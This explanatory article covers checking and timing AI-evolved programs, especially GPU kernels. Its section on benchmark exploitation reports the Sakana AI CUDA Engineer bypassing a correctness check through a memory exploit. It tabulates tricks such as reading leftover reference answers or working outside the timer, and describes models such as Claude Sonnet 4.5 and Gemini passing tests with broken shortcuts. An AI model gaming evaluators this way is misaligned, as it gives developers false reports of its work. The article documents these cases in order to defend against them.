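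The links between problems are also useful as algorithms. If a program translates problem A into problem B, a faster method for B gives a faster method for A. Alman and Vassilevska Williams used this to improve many algorithms at once, including one for tree edit distance, a measure of how much two branching structures differ that people use to compare RNA molecules and XML documents. Its new exponent is also 2.9995, so biologists will not notice a difference in running time. If a researcher later finds a practical method for the core problem, the same links could still speed up the others, provided the translations are fast enough.

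Proving a lower limit on what a technique can achieve can also save effort. For example, the laser method applied to the Coppersmith–Winograd tensor can't bring the exponent of matrix multiplication below 2.3, so researchers hoping for an exponent close to 2 would need a different technique. Whether an algorithm with such an exponent exists is still unknown.

A lower exponent is most likely to make programs faster when the gap between the exponents is wide and the constants are small. The fast Fourier transform, which engineers use widely, reduced a calculation of about *n*² steps to about *n* log *n*, roughly 50,000 times fewer at a million data points before constants. Strassen's method lowers the exponent much less, but its constant is only three times that of the schoolbook method, so some libraries use it for a few levels on large matrices. Researchers are also developing methods that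 fall between these practical ones and the galactic ones. *Exploiting the Structure in Tensor Decompositions* (2026) describes a method by Schwartz and Zwecher that starts from a 44×44 grid and has the best exponent of any exact method with a starting grid of moderate size. A program can at least run such a method, although the large grid requires many additions.

Cryptography is different because its designers choose huge values of *n*. *What AI math is like* judges most of the recent AI-found algorithms galactic but mentions a rumored attack on elliptic curves, the basis of many digital signatures. The attack would take on the order of *n*^(1/3) steps, where *n* is the number of possible keys, compared with about *n*^(1/2) for the standard attack. For common curves, *n* is about 2^256, so the number of steps would fall from 2^128 to about 2^85, a factor of about 7 trillion. Even with a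 constant a million times larger, the rumored attack would be about 7 million times faster.

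## Checking that the faster program is still correct

Unlike the new exponents for 3SUM and matrix multiplication, programs from code evolution usually come without proofs. The easiest way for a program to run faster is to do less work. If it skips part of the job and the evaluator doesn't detect this, it gets a top score and influences later attempts. Scoring well through a flaw in the evaluator, instead of by doing the task faster, is called *benchmark exploitation* or reward hacking. It can happen without anyone intending it, because a search that tries thousands of programs is likely to find any loophole that a small edit can reach.

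### The AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025 the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that writes kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs. It translates an operation written in PyTorch, a popular library for building AI models, into a CUDA kernel, then evolves faster versions. The company claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times for common PyTorch operations, as Halfacree (2025) reported in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

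The typical gain was far smaller, even by the company's own account. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) tested the system on KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks taken from AI models. The kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch on 186 tasks. The median speedup was 1.52 on those tasks and 1.34 on all 250. Only exceptional operations reached 50 or more. One was multiplication by a diagonal matrix, with a speedup of about 57. That is plausible if the baseline is wasteful, because a diagonal matrix is zero everywhere off its diagonal, and a program that skips the zeros can easily beat one that multiplies by all of them.

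Outside programmers tested the published kernels within a day. One kernel that Sakana had reported as 150 times faster than PyTorch was actually 3 times slower. Sakana had already thrown out some early results in which the system reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run. But the system had also found what Sakana called "a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which let it avoid the correctness check in a number of cases.

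By February 24 Sakana had apologized and said it was revising its paper and results. In the statement, which Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer* reproduces, the company thanked readers for finding the problem and named one of them, @main_horse. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha told Nikkei Asia that the gain was closer to 10% to 100% in preliminary results, which is a speedup of 1.1 to 2 times.

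The revised work, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), reports an average speedup of 3.13 for an updated system on 200 of the KernelBench tasks. Without the tasks that had exploitable flaws, the average fell to 1.49. Some kernels had passed KernelBench's checks with fake speedups of 50 to 120, and a single fake speedup of 100 among 200 tasks raises the average by about 0.5. A few extreme values hardly change a median, which may be why the original median of 1.52 was so close to the corrected average, though the two figures cover different sets of tasks. The paper also introduces a new benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each kernel in several input settings and on which the best kernels reached a speedup of about 2.5.

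### How a program can seem fast without doing the work

*KernelBench v0.1*, from Stanford's Scaling Intelligence Lab, reports many such cases and describes four common patterns. The table pairs each pattern with a defense.

| What the program does | Why it scores well | Defense |
|---|---|---|
| Calls an existing library routine instead of doing the work in a new kernel | The library's answers are correct | Replace the routine's output with noise and see whether the final answer changes |
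| Contains a new kernel but never calls it | Some other routine supplies the answer | Record which kernels run on the GPU |
| Computes nothing | The evaluator reads memory where the reference program left the correct answer | Fill that memory with junk before each run |
| Does some of the work outside the timed period | The answer is correct and the recorded time is too short | Wait for the whole GPU to finish before stopping the timer |

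The programs in the first two rows give correct answers. Someone who only wants the job to run faster may be happy with a library call, provided it really saves time. But a library call undermines a claim about what the AI wrote, and it is a serious problem for researchers who want to train or compare models that write kernels.

The lab also recommends checking each claim against the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices by the schoolbook method takes 2 × 4096³, or about 137 billion, operations. Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second in the 16-bit format that AI models often use, so the arithmetic takes at least 0.14 milliseconds. Moving the three matrices to and from memory takes at least 0.03 milliseconds, but the chip can do this during the arithmetic, so it doesn't raise the minimum. A schoolbook kernel that finishes in less than 0.14 milliseconds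 can't be doing the whole multiplication. The minimum also limits the possible speedup, so if a library already takes 0.2 milliseconds, a correct schoolbook kernel can be at most about 1.4 times as fast.

Some tasks are so badly designed that a useless program passes without any trick. Evaluators commonly run the new kernel and a reference program on the same inputs and compare the outputs (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding the Impact of Tolerance Threshold in Automated GPU Kernel Optimization*). Rounding means the outputs rarely match exactly, so evaluators allow some error, commonly 0.01 plus 1% of the correct value. If the correct answer is 5, anything between about 4.94 and 5.06 passes. But if all the correct answers are within 0.01 of zero, a program that always returns zero passes too. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, filtered out 43 KernelBench tasks for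 such reasons, including some where the correct answer was the same for every input.

Benchmark exploitation is also common outside GPU programming. GSO, a benchmark that asks models to speed up real software projects, requires a solution to pass the project's tests and reach at least 95% of a human expert's speedup. GPT-5 compared each solution with the expert's and voted several times on whether it exploited the tests, and GSO's developers checked hundreds of these verdicts by hand. On average, 30% of attempts by leading 2025 models were exploits, and 18% of attempts were exploits that passed the correctness tests. For some models, such as OpenAI's o3, the latter figure was as high as 30%. Most of the exploits that passed the tests were too slow to meet the speed requirement, so only 1% to 5% of attempts were exploits that met both requirements.

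Individual cases show how easily such changes go undetected. One task was to speed up the selection of rows from a table, which is much quicker when the row numbers are consecutive. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the program test for this by checking only the first, middle and last numbers. When asked for rows 0, 1, 2, 7 and 4, the program therefore returned row 3 instead of row 7, but the tests included no such list. A Gemini model sped up another library by deleting code that users need to save certain objects to disk.

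GPT-5 replaced a 16-bit exponential function with a table of all 65,536 possible answers. The developers counted this as an exploit because it sped up only the case that some tests used. But a user who needs only that case might consider it a real improvement.

### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

A wrong program can also pass without exploiting anything if the tests are too easy. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah and Shrestha (2026) audited 2,638 machine-written kernels from the public training data of a system called Dr. Kernel. The system's own pipeline had recorded a speedup for each kernel, which Shah and Shrestha take to mean that it had accepted them all as correct. They found that 39.5% were broken regardless of the tolerance chosen, and that 62.1% had at least one violation.

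Each kernel is supposed to replace a particular PyTorch program, so the audit treats that program's behavior as correct. Ten checks applied to this collection, and the table gives the failure rates for six of them. Each rate is the share of kernels that failed, out of those the check could test.

| Property | Kernels that failed |
|---|---|
| Passes on invalid or infinite values in the input | 34.2% |
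| Gives the right values on varied and extreme inputs | 23.6% |
| Works on inputs of other shapes | 18.1% |
| Keeps 32-bit running totals when the input is in 16 bits | 13.8% |
| Keeps rounding errors in long sums within a calculated limit | 13.7% |
| Gives identical output in five runs | 4.9% |

Rounding errors partly cancel, so in a sum of *N* numbers they grow roughly with √*N*. The audit's calculated limit for sums is therefore about 4ε√*N* times the scale of the values, where ε is the relative precision of the number format. For a million numbers in 32-bit arithmetic, this comes to about 0.0005, which is about 20 times stricter than the usual tolerance of 0.01.

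The 39.5% depends heavily on the check in the first row. A chip marks the result of an invalid operation, such as zero divided by zero, as NaN ("not a number"). Many of the kernels turned NaN or infinity into an ordinary number, and 868 of the 1,043 kernels behind the 39.5% failed this check. Without the check, the 39.5% falls to 8.7% and the 62.1% falls to 42.9%. An engineer who knows such values never reach the kernel can reasonably use the lower figures. During AI training, though, NaN is often the first sign that something has gone wrong, and if a kernel replaces it with an ordinary number, training continues on corrupted data.

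An overly strict audit would also reject good kernels, so Shah and Shrestha ran several controls. Seven kernels they had written themselves passed every applicable check, although they had used six of the seven to set the tolerances. They added errors of known size to correct results and confirmed that each threshold lay between normal rounding noise and a real fault, though only narrowly for one check. They also ran KernelBench's own correctness code on 1,030 of the kernels, and it agreed with their copy of the standard test 98.5% of the time. The standard test accepted 1,487 kernels that the audit rejected, and rejected only 14 that the audit accepted.

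The most informative control was a manual review of 31 kernels that had passed the standard test but failed the audit. Sixteen were plainly broken, eight were wrong only under a stricter tolerance, and seven were outside the audit's proper scope. Shah and Shrestha chose these cases to cover every type of failure, so the proportions don't carry over to all 1,487, but they suggest that a rejection by the audit is a reason to inspect the code, not proof that the kernel is wrong. In one rejected kernel, the fault itself produced the recorded speedup of 4.04. The kernel returned its answer in the same piece of memory on every call, so each new answer overwrote the last.

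Shah and Shrestha also tested 213 kernels from Sakana's archive that the AI CUDA Engineer's own records marked as correct. Leaving aside failures in number formats the kernels were never meant to handle, 43 (20.2%) failed at least one test. Of these, 37 failed when the shape of the input changed, and only one gave wrong values on varied inputs. Most of the 43 would therefore be safe for someone who always uses the original shape.

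### What stronger tests find

By mid-2026, leading models could easily pass most of KernelBench, so whether a kernel passes now depends mainly on how good the tests are. Two studies from November 2026, by mostly the same researchers, measured this.

*KernelMutate* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) collected 838 CUDA kernels, including some from Sakana's archive. Of these, 548 passed five random tests. Those 548 then went through a broader set of tests, with 21 patterns of input values, other number formats and repeated calls. In the ordinary 32-bit format, 136 of them (25%) failed. A further 362 failed only in 16-bit formats, mostly because they did not accept such inputs, which their makers may never have promised to support. The 25% is therefore the more useful figure. Running more random tests of the same type was less effective than varying the tests. For example, one common operation replaces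 negative numbers with zero. A faulty version may also overwrite the original data, but repeated tests will never reveal this if their inputs contain no negative numbers.

The other study, *KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), tested six validators, the parts of evaluators that accept or reject a kernel, on 716 cases. Of the kernels that a validator accepted and the researchers' audit could judge, 52% to 67% failed the audit, depending on the validator. Most of these failures were kernels that used a library routine for the main calculation. The study's policy forbade this, but the original instructions to the AI systems generally had not. The relevant figure for someone who cares only about correct answers is the share of accepted kernels in which the audit found wrong outputs, which was 4% to 10% in the two largest collections.

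Stricter checking also leaves fewer kernels to use. The validators rejected 5% to 12% of the kernels that passed the audit. In a further experiment, the researchers used each validator to choose one of five kernels for each of 232 tasks. The validators accepted a kernel for 40% to 91% of the tasks, but human reviewers judged 15% to 41% of the chosen kernels unsafe, again counting undeclared library use as unsafe. When the researchers used the audit to choose instead, only one or two of the 62 chosen kernels were unsafe, but 73% of the tasks were left with no kernel.

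Li and colleagues also timed 132 kernels with published speedups from Sakana's archive and another system, CUDA-L1. The median published speedup was 1.28, but the median they measured was 1.09. Differences in hardware and settings may explain some of the drop, so it doesn't prove that the published speedups were exaggerated. Only 22 of the 132 kernels passed the audit.

### A minimum protocol

Strict checks can be part of the search itself. *Towards Certificate-Driven Software Porting* (Jha, Ghosh and Ganesh, 2026) used code evolution to move two functions of Geant4, a particle-physics simulator, from ordinary processors to GPUs. Each candidate faced formal checks, numerical comparisons, tests of physical behavior and GPU safety tests. When a candidate failed, the system recorded what the failure ruled out and blocked later candidates that repeated the mistake. This raised the share of candidates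 that passed the required checks from 55% to 90%. The final functions ran 13.8 and 23.5 times as fast as the originals, including the time to convert and transfer data.

Someone assessing a finished program can do most of the following without access to the search that produced it.

1. Vary the shape of the input. Include sizes that don't divide evenly, since GPU kernels split their work into blocks and often go wrong at the edges.
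2. Try special values: zeros, negative numbers, very large and very small numbers, infinities and NaN. One kernel in Shah and Shrestha's audit returned NaN when the input was a million, a perfectly ordinary number.
3. Run the program several times and compare the results. In Wafer's *A 104x (?) Speedup on KernelBench* (2026), a company that optimizes kernels describes one that was reading garbage from memory. It passed every check, with a speedup of 104.89, until the team added a test for identical output.
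4. Compare the output with a higher-precision reference. Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, demonstrates three types of bug that pass the standard test but fail against a 64-bit reference on varied inputs. The reference also helps to set the tolerance: if the old 32-bit program differs from it by a certain amount, the new program should not differ by many times more.
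5. Use fresh inputs that played no part in the search, and generate them after the program is final. A program can't contain stored answers to questions that didn't exist when the search ended.
6. Test the evaluator by planting known faults in a correct program and counting how many it catches. *Measuring the Checker* (2026) applies this method to kernel benchmarks.
7. Have a person read the winning code. The Stanford lab strongly recommends this for any high score, because new exploits keep appearing after developers fix the old ones. Language models can help with the first pass, but the three AI reviewers that Sakana built for its revised system were only 73% to 82% accurate.
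8. Prove correctness where possible, because tests cover only the inputs that someone tried. Vu and Tan (2026), in *Racer*, present a tool that looks for bugs by comparing kernels symbolically, as formulas, instead of running them on particular numbers. A proof covers only what its specification states. If the specification treats arithmetic as exact, for instance, the proof gives no assurance about rounding errors, and the numerical tests are still necessary.

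## Measuring running time properly

Once a new GPU kernel has passed its correctness tests, the program that times it has to wait for the GPU to finish before taking the final clock reading. The main processor only tells the GPU to start, then carries on with its own work. As Speechmatics explains in a guide to timing GPU code, a simple timer may therefore record how long the launch took instead of how long the kernel ran.

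### The timing procedure

Before timing an operation, the tester has to decide which steps count as part of it. One line of Python may launch several kernels, copy data and wait for results. MLC's *Measuring and Analyzing GPU Kernel Performance* advises choosing which of these steps to include and using the same boundary for every program. If a new kernel needs its data in a special layout and the tester doesn't time the conversion, the kernel will look faster than it is in use.

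Both programs should run on the same machine, with the same software versions and inputs, and nothing else should be using the GPU. According to *KREX* (2026), which describes a system for testing kernels on shared GPUs, only the timing requires exclusive use of the GPU, and timing is often a small part of the whole test.

Timings should exclude the first few runs, because they include one-time work such as loading and compiling code. The timing tool described in CuPy's *Performance Best Practices* does a few warm-up runs, places markers in the GPU's queue before and after the function, and waits for the GPU to reach the second marker.

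Very short kernels are still hard to time. Dozens of the original KernelBench problems took only microseconds, so the time needed to launch a kernel could hide the difference between a fast one and a slow one. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab enlarged the inputs until most problems took 1 to 15 milliseconds. The time for one simple operation rose from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. Another solution is to time several launches together and divide by the number of launches. In *What Irregularity Costs* (2026), a comparison of GPU programming languages, one program occasionally appeared to take four times as long when launches were timed singly. The kernel's own time was steady, and the delay came from the main processor, which took about 130 microseconds to wake up and detect that the GPU had finished.

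A GPU also keeps recently used data in a cache, a small, fast memory. On a kernel's second run, its inputs may already be in the cache, which would be unlikely in a large program where other operations had run in between. Testers therefore often overwrite the cache before each timed run.

Clock speed is a larger problem. A GPU speeds up and slows down with its temperature and power use, typically by 5% to 15% between measurements taken minutes or hours apart, according to *Hardware-Attributed Operator Profiling for PyTorch* (2026). *What Irregularity Costs* records an 80% rise within one session, from 1,575 to 2,842 MHz. Fixing the clock at a speed the chip can sustain makes the comparison fairer, but it can also change the result, because a slower clock delays arithmetic more than memory access. In *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026), a measuring tool's default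 setting held one Nvidia chip at about half its normal clock speed, and the kernels took more than 1.8 times as long. The final comparison is therefore worth repeating at the clock speeds the chip will use in production.

If a tester runs the old program 50 times and then the new one 50 times, any drift in clock speed looks like a difference between the programs. Alternating them, or running them in random order, prevents this. *SANTA++* (2026), which presents a faster version of an operation in language models, could not rely on a fixed clock speed, and all 60 of its timing runs drifted by more than 5%. It kept every run, alternated the two methods, and reversed the starting order between rounds.

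The last step is to report the spread of the measurements as well as the median. A 2% gain means little if two sets of runs of the *same* program differ by 3%. The checklist in *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) also recommends measuring this noise in the current GPU session rather than reusing an estimate from an earlier one.

Timing each program only once can make a whole benchmark unreliable. Le, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Performance Benchmarks for LLMs*, retimed 1,538 pairs of Python programs from four benchmarks. Each pair had an ordinary solution and one that the benchmark presented as faster. Two of the benchmarks, which supplied 1,256 of the pairs, had run each program only once. After 30 runs of each program, only 94 of the "faster" versions (6.1%) were significantly faster, and a few of those may be false positives, since a test at the 5% threshold flags some pairs even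 when their speeds don't differ. Noise was only part of the problem, because in a sample of 308 pairs without a significant speedup, 99 had no change that could matter for speed, and the other 209 had a plausible improvement that the benchmark's inputs were too undemanding to reveal.

### Bias that repetition does not remove

Repetition averages out random variation, but not an error that is the same in every run. The classic study of such errors is *Producing Wrong Data Without Doing Anything Obviously Wrong!* by Mytkowicz, Diwan and colleagues (2009). It measured how much faster programs run when compiled with gcc's O3 optimization setting instead of O2, while varying details that should not matter.

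One detail was link order, the order in which a tool joins the compiled pieces of a program. For the benchmark program perlbench, 33 link orders gave speedups from 0.92 to 1.10, so the same optimization appeared to slow the program in one build and speed it up in another. Another detail was the total length of the environment variables, text settings that the operating system passes to every program. Lengthening an unused variable made the speedup of another program, lbm, vary from 0.88 to 1.09. In a tiny loop written to show the effect, the running time often changed by about 33%, and once by almost 300%.

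Both details change where code or data sits in memory, and processors handle some positions faster than others. When Mytkowicz and colleagues forced one region of memory, the stack, to start at a fixed address, the effect of the environment variables disappeared in every program except perlbench, which also copies those variables elsewhere. Measurements for any one layout were highly repeatable, so running a single build many times would not have revealed the bias. Even the average over 12 programs varied by 7% between layouts. None of 133 papers from recent conferences dealt with this bias adequately, and their median reported speedup was 10%.

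The remedy is to vary the layout on purpose. Across 484 combinations of 22 link orders and 22 environment sizes, the speedup for perlbench was 1.007 ± 0.003, so the optimization did help, but by less than 1%.

Later tools automate this. *STABILIZER* (Curtsinger and Berger, 2013) places functions and data at random addresses and moves the functions again every half second, so that a single run samples many layouts, with a median slowdown under 7%. Using it, Curtsinger and Berger could not distinguish the effect of compiling at O3 instead of O2 from noise across a standard set of programs. *DeTRAP* (2024), which describes a security method, built 100 layouts of each program and compared the fastest ones. Repeated runs of one build differed by less than 0.1%, but a new layout could change performance by 1% or more.

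This matters for code evolution because almost any edit changes the layout. If a tester times only one build of an evolved program and finds it 1% faster on an ordinary processor, the gain may come entirely from the layout. Someone who keeps running that exact build still benefits, but the next unrelated edit could remove the gain.

### Averaging several speedups

Suppose a new program has a speedup of 10 over an old one on one test and 0.1 on another. The arithmetic mean is 5.05. The old program's speedups over the new one are 0.1 and 10, which also average 5.05, so each program seems to be about five times as fast as the other. The geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* speedups, avoids this contradiction. It is √(10 × 0.1) = 1 in both directions.

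The geometric mean of the speedups gives every test equal weight, however long the test runs, so it can't be used to predict how long a real job will take. In both rows below, the two speedups are 10 and 0.1.

| Old times | New times | Speedup of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 s and 10 s | 1 s and 100 s | 20/101 = 0.2 |
| 100 s and 1 s | 10 s and 10 s | 101/20 = 5.05 |

The arithmetic mean is right in the second row only because the new program spends the same time on both tests. Someone who knows their mix of work should add up each program's times and divide one total by the other. The geometric mean is a reasonable choice for comparing programs on a set of tests when nobody knows the mix.

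### The fastest of many noisy candidates

When a search picks the fastest of many candidates, the winner is usually both faster than average and luckier than average.

In this example, the true speeds of 1,000 candidates vary around the old program's speed with a standard deviation of 1%, and a single timing has a random error of 2%. If both follow a bell curve, the averages are as follows.

| | Each candidate timed once | Each candidate timed 25 times |
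|---|---|---|
| Random error | 2% | 0.4% |
| Winner's measured gain | 7.2% | 3.5% |
| Winner's true gain | 1.4% | 3.0% |

When each candidate is timed once, about four-fifths of the winner's measured gain is luck. Fresh runs of the winner would show a gain of about 1.4%, because the luck doesn't carry over. The second column shows that noisy timing also makes the search choose worse programs. Timing every candidate 25 times takes a lot of computation, so a sensible compromise is to time them all once, time the best few many times, and then time the chosen one again for the published figure. The bias returns if that last measurement influences the choice, or if the developers repeat it until they get a number they like.

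### The minimum time that the hardware allows

Some claims are impossible whatever the timing procedure. The minimum of 0.14 milliseconds for multiplying two 4096×4096 matrices on an H100 by the schoolbook method comes from a general rule:

minimum time = the larger of (operations ÷ peak operations per second) and (data moved ÷ memory bandwidth).

Arithmetic sets the limit for those matrices, but simple operations are usually limited by memory bandwidth, which is the amount of data the chip can move to and from its main memory per second. For example, a kernel might replace the negative numbers in a list with zero. If the list has a billion 16-bit numbers, the kernel reads 2 gigabytes and writes 2 gigabytes. Nvidia's B200 chip can move 8 terabytes per second, so the job takes at least 4 × 10⁹ / (8 × 10¹²) seconds, or 0.5 milliseconds. If an existing library needs 0.65 milliseconds, the largest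 possible speedup is 1.3. An announced speedup of 5 must be wrong, because it would mean a time of 0.13 milliseconds, which is below the minimum.

The calculated limit is correct only if it counts the data the kernel has to move to and from memory. A small list may still be in the cache from an earlier run, so the kernel can legitimately run faster than the limit. A kernel that combines two operations can avoid writing the intermediate result to memory, so its limit has to be calculated for the combined operation.

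Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, a benchmark from Nvidia, score kernels against this limit, which engineers call the "speed of light". The benchmark has 235 problems from 124 AI models. Its timing procedure includes most of the steps above: 10 warm-up runs, then 50 timed runs in each of three trials, with a cleared cache and a clock fixed at 1,500 MHz. If *T* is the kernel's time, *T*_b the baseline's and *T*_min the limit, the score is

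*S* = (*T*_b − *T*_min) / ((*T* − *T*_min) + (*T*_b − *T*_min)).

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. In the example above, a kernel that took 0.55 milliseconds would have a speedup of only 1.18 but a score of 0.75, because the baseline was already close to the limit. Since all scores lie between 0 and 1 and incorrect kernels get 0, Lin and colleagues summarize the whole benchmark with the arithmetic mean of the scores.

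They tested the benchmark with kernels from their own AI agents, using the supplied PyTorch programs as the baseline. The median score was 0.732, which corresponds to closing about 63% of the gap between the baseline and the limit. Speedup over PyTorch had almost no correlation with distance from the limit. Some kernels were 10 times as fast as PyTorch but still took more than 10 times the minimum time.

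Such kernels can still score well, though. When both programs are far from the limit, the score is close to *s*/(*s* + 1), where *s* is the ordinary speedup, so a speedup of 10 earns at least 0.91 however much room is left. Nvidia's team plans to score against stronger baselines, which makes this less likely. Reporting *T*/*T*_min next to the score would solve the problem by showing how far the kernel is from the limit. The limit can also be wrong in either direction. The tool that calculates it uses only the shapes of the inputs, so it doesn't account for savings from data with many repeated values, and a chip that slows down to control its temperature may never get near the limit.

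### Separating the model, the tools and the hardware

Even a good measurement of one program is weak evidence about the AI system that wrote it, since the same system may write something quite different next time. *HPCAgent-Bench* (Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark designed to find out which parts of such a system make a difference. It has 722 kernels, drawn from short loops, scientific programs and machine learning. Each comparison changes only one part, such as the model, the tools, the instructions or the *harness* (the software that runs the model and carries out its commands).

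A separate program grades the kernels on inputs that the AI never sees. It compares median times after a warm-up run and records a speedup of 1 unless a statistical test supports a larger one. The score for each kernel is the geometric mean over several inputs. Kernels that a system fails to solve don't count towards its average speedup, so failing the hard ones can raise that average. The benchmark also reports the share of kernels solved, which reveals such failures, and it compares the speed of two systems only on kernels that both solved.

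Budanaz and colleagues first measured how much results vary between identical runs. They gave one text-searching task to Qwen3.8-27B 20 times, and the speedups ranged from 0.51 to nearly 100. In five runs the model wrote the textbook algorithm, with a median speedup of 0.90, and in four it wrote a multithreaded table lookup, with a median of 79. Other tasks varied less. From this variation, they calculated that a comparison on 40 kernels, with one run per kernel, can reliably detect only differences of at least about 1.3 to 2 times, depending on the model. If a company reports a 10% improvement from a new tool after one run per task, the improvement may therefore be random variation.

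Of the 48 comparisons, 37 were inconclusive, six showed a significant change in speed, and five showed that any change was smaller than a factor of 1.2. (The first version of the paper, from October 14, counted two significant changes in 40 comparisons.) Pooling the comparisons gave clearer answers. A package of advice about the programming language made the resulting programs 1.05 times as fast, with a 95% range of 0.99 to 1.11, so it had little or no effect. Without the tool that reported the speed of its attempts, the model produced programs that ran at 0.86 times their previous speed on loops and 0.81 times on scientific programs. Replacing the harness, Claude Code, with one of two others made no significant difference.

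The choice of model mattered more, but how much depended on the task. Qwen3.8-27B's programs were 1.26 times as fast as OSS-120B's on loops for an ordinary processor, and 7.3 times as fast on machine-learning tasks for one GPU. All three models in the study have downloadable weights, so the results may not apply to the strongest commercial models.

The hardware made the largest difference. On 40 loop kernels, Qwen3.8-27B's programs had an average speedup of 3.2 on an ordinary processor and 52.6 on a GPU. Both figures use the same ordinary-processor program as the baseline, and the GPU figure excludes the time spent moving data to the GPU. Hand-tuned GPU programs had a speedup of 36.5 over that baseline, so most of the model's 52.6 came from using a GPU, and its speedup was only about 1.4 times that of the hand-tuned programs.

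## Choosing a fair baseline

A slow baseline raises a speedup just as much as a fast new program does. For example, the same GPU programs from Qwen3.8-27B had a speedup of 52.6 over one baseline and about 1.4 over another.

### From plain Python to tuned C

*There's plenty of room at the Top* (Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues, 2020) argued that as chips improve more slowly, gains in speed will have to come from software, algorithms and hardware design. One of its examples is a four-line matrix multiplication in Python. Translating the code into C made it 47 times as fast, and tuning the C for the processor brought it to 62,806 times the original speed, according to *Paper notes*, Mytton's summary of the article.

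Tao Schardl, who co-wrote the article, went through a similar example in an MIT lecture. The table shows the times for multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices from *Revisiting Matrix Multiplication* (Schardl, 2023). The last column compares the same tuned C program, which takes 0.39 seconds, with each of the others.

| Baseline | Time | Speedup of the tuned C program |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Python | 21,042 s | 53,000 |
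| Java | 2,387 s | 6,000 |
| Plain C | 1,156 s | 2,900 |
| C with the loops in a better order | 178 s | 450 |
| The same, with the compiler's optimizations on | 55 s | 140 |
| The same, using all the processor's cores | 3.0 s | 7.7 |
| The same, with the matrices split into blocks | 1.3 s | 3.3 |
| The same, with several numbers per instruction | 0.70 s | 1.8 |
| Intel's library, timed on a single call | 0.41 s | 1.03 |
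| Intel's library, timed on repeated calls | about 0.30 s | 0.8 |

All the hand-written versions do the same number of arithmetic operations, and every change from one to the next is standard engineering. If an AI system turned the Python program into the 55-second one, it would be accurate to report a speedup of 385, but Intel's library would still be about 180 times faster than that.

The last two rows show that testers can also underrate a baseline by accident. The original test took each program's best time from five runs, but each run did only one multiplication, and the first call to Intel's library is slower than later ones. When Schardl's programs did many multiplications per run, the library's time fell to about 0.30 seconds and the tuned program's stayed near 0.39. Lecture slides in FastCode's *mxm demo* (2024) still give 0.41 seconds for the library and call the tuned program "competitive"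 with it. The library's settings matter too. On a newer machine, the old tuned program took 0.12 seconds, while the library took 0.11 or 0.06 depending on how it divided the work among cores.

The earliest improvements to neglected code are often the largest, and later ones may be smaller and take a lot of effort, according to MIT CSAIL's account of its 2020 *Science* article. The laboratory also explains that much ordinary software is slow because programmers save time by reusing general code for specific jobs. If each of twenty layers of such code is 80% as efficient as a custom solution, the result is roughly 100 times slower than it could be. A 100-fold speedup over ordinary software may therefore require no new idea.

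A baseline's programming language is a poor guide to its strength. In *A graphical user interface software for lattice QCD* (2024), a Python program multiplied two 2000 × 2000 matrices in 0.117 seconds, while a C++ program took 82.268 seconds, about 700 times as long. The Python program used NumPy, which calls an optimized library for the multiplication, while the C++ program used a plain triple loop.

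### Baselines for GPU code

Developers often compare new kernels with PyTorch, but "faster than PyTorch" can mean several things. By default, PyTorch runs a model one operation at a time. It also has a compiler that can combine operations, and a programmer can usually switch it on with one line of code.

Suppose a program multiplies each of a billion 16-bit numbers by a constant, adds another constant, and replaces negative results with zero. Uncompiled PyTorch launches three kernels, each of which has to read and write the whole list. That takes at least 0.5 milliseconds per kernel on a B200, or 1.5 milliseconds in total. A compiler can combine the three steps into one kernel that reads and writes the list once, which takes at least 0.5 milliseconds. A new kernel that also combines the steps can run about three times as fast as the uncompiled code, but it can hardly beat the compiled code.

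Compiling makes less difference to a single large matrix multiplication, because PyTorch already passes that work to cuBLAS, Nvidia's own library. Such libraries are strong baselines. In *High Performance Matrix Multiplication*, Ethan Davis (2025) found that for square matrices with 10,000 or more rows, cuBLAS was faster than a CUDA kernel Davis had written, which was faster than three CPU programs. So a new kernel that beats hand-written CUDA code may still be slower than cuBLAS.

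Libraries don't cover every operation, though, and they can lag behind research. For attention, the step in which a language model relates each word to the others, researchers have published kernels such as FlashAttention that run far faster than a direct translation of the formula. A developer who claims a record for such an operation has to compare the new kernel with the best published one, even if that one is harder to install.

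### Conditions that must match

Even a strong baseline gives a misleading result if it runs under different conditions from the new program. Differences in numerical precision are easy to miss. A 16-bit number takes half the memory of a 32-bit one, so a kernel limited by memory bandwidth can run up to twice as fast after a change of format, even if the algorithm is no better. For matrix multiplication the speedup can be much larger, since the H100 can do about 15 times as many operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic as in standard 32-bit arithmetic. If 16 bits are accurate enough, the baseline should use them too.

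A fair comparison also runs both programs on the same hardware. In the matrix example, using all the processor's cores made the program 18 times as fast, so comparing a program on all cores with one on a single core can account for most of a 20-fold speedup. Comparing a GPU with an ordinary processor is reasonable for someone deciding whether to buy a GPU, but it is a bad way to judge the code. If output quality can vary, as with a schedule or a delivery route, the faster program also has to produce equally good results.

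### Expert placement

*Barbarians at the Gate* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of one program with two very different speedups. The paper describes using OpenEvolve, an open-source program based on AlphaEvolve, on 11 problems in computer systems design, including expert placement. Many large language models contain subnetworks called experts, and each piece of text passes through only a few of them. Operators spread the experts across many GPUs, but a popular expert can overload its GPU while other GPUs are nearly idle. A balancing program therefore copies the popular experts and reassigns the copies to GPUs whenever the load changes.

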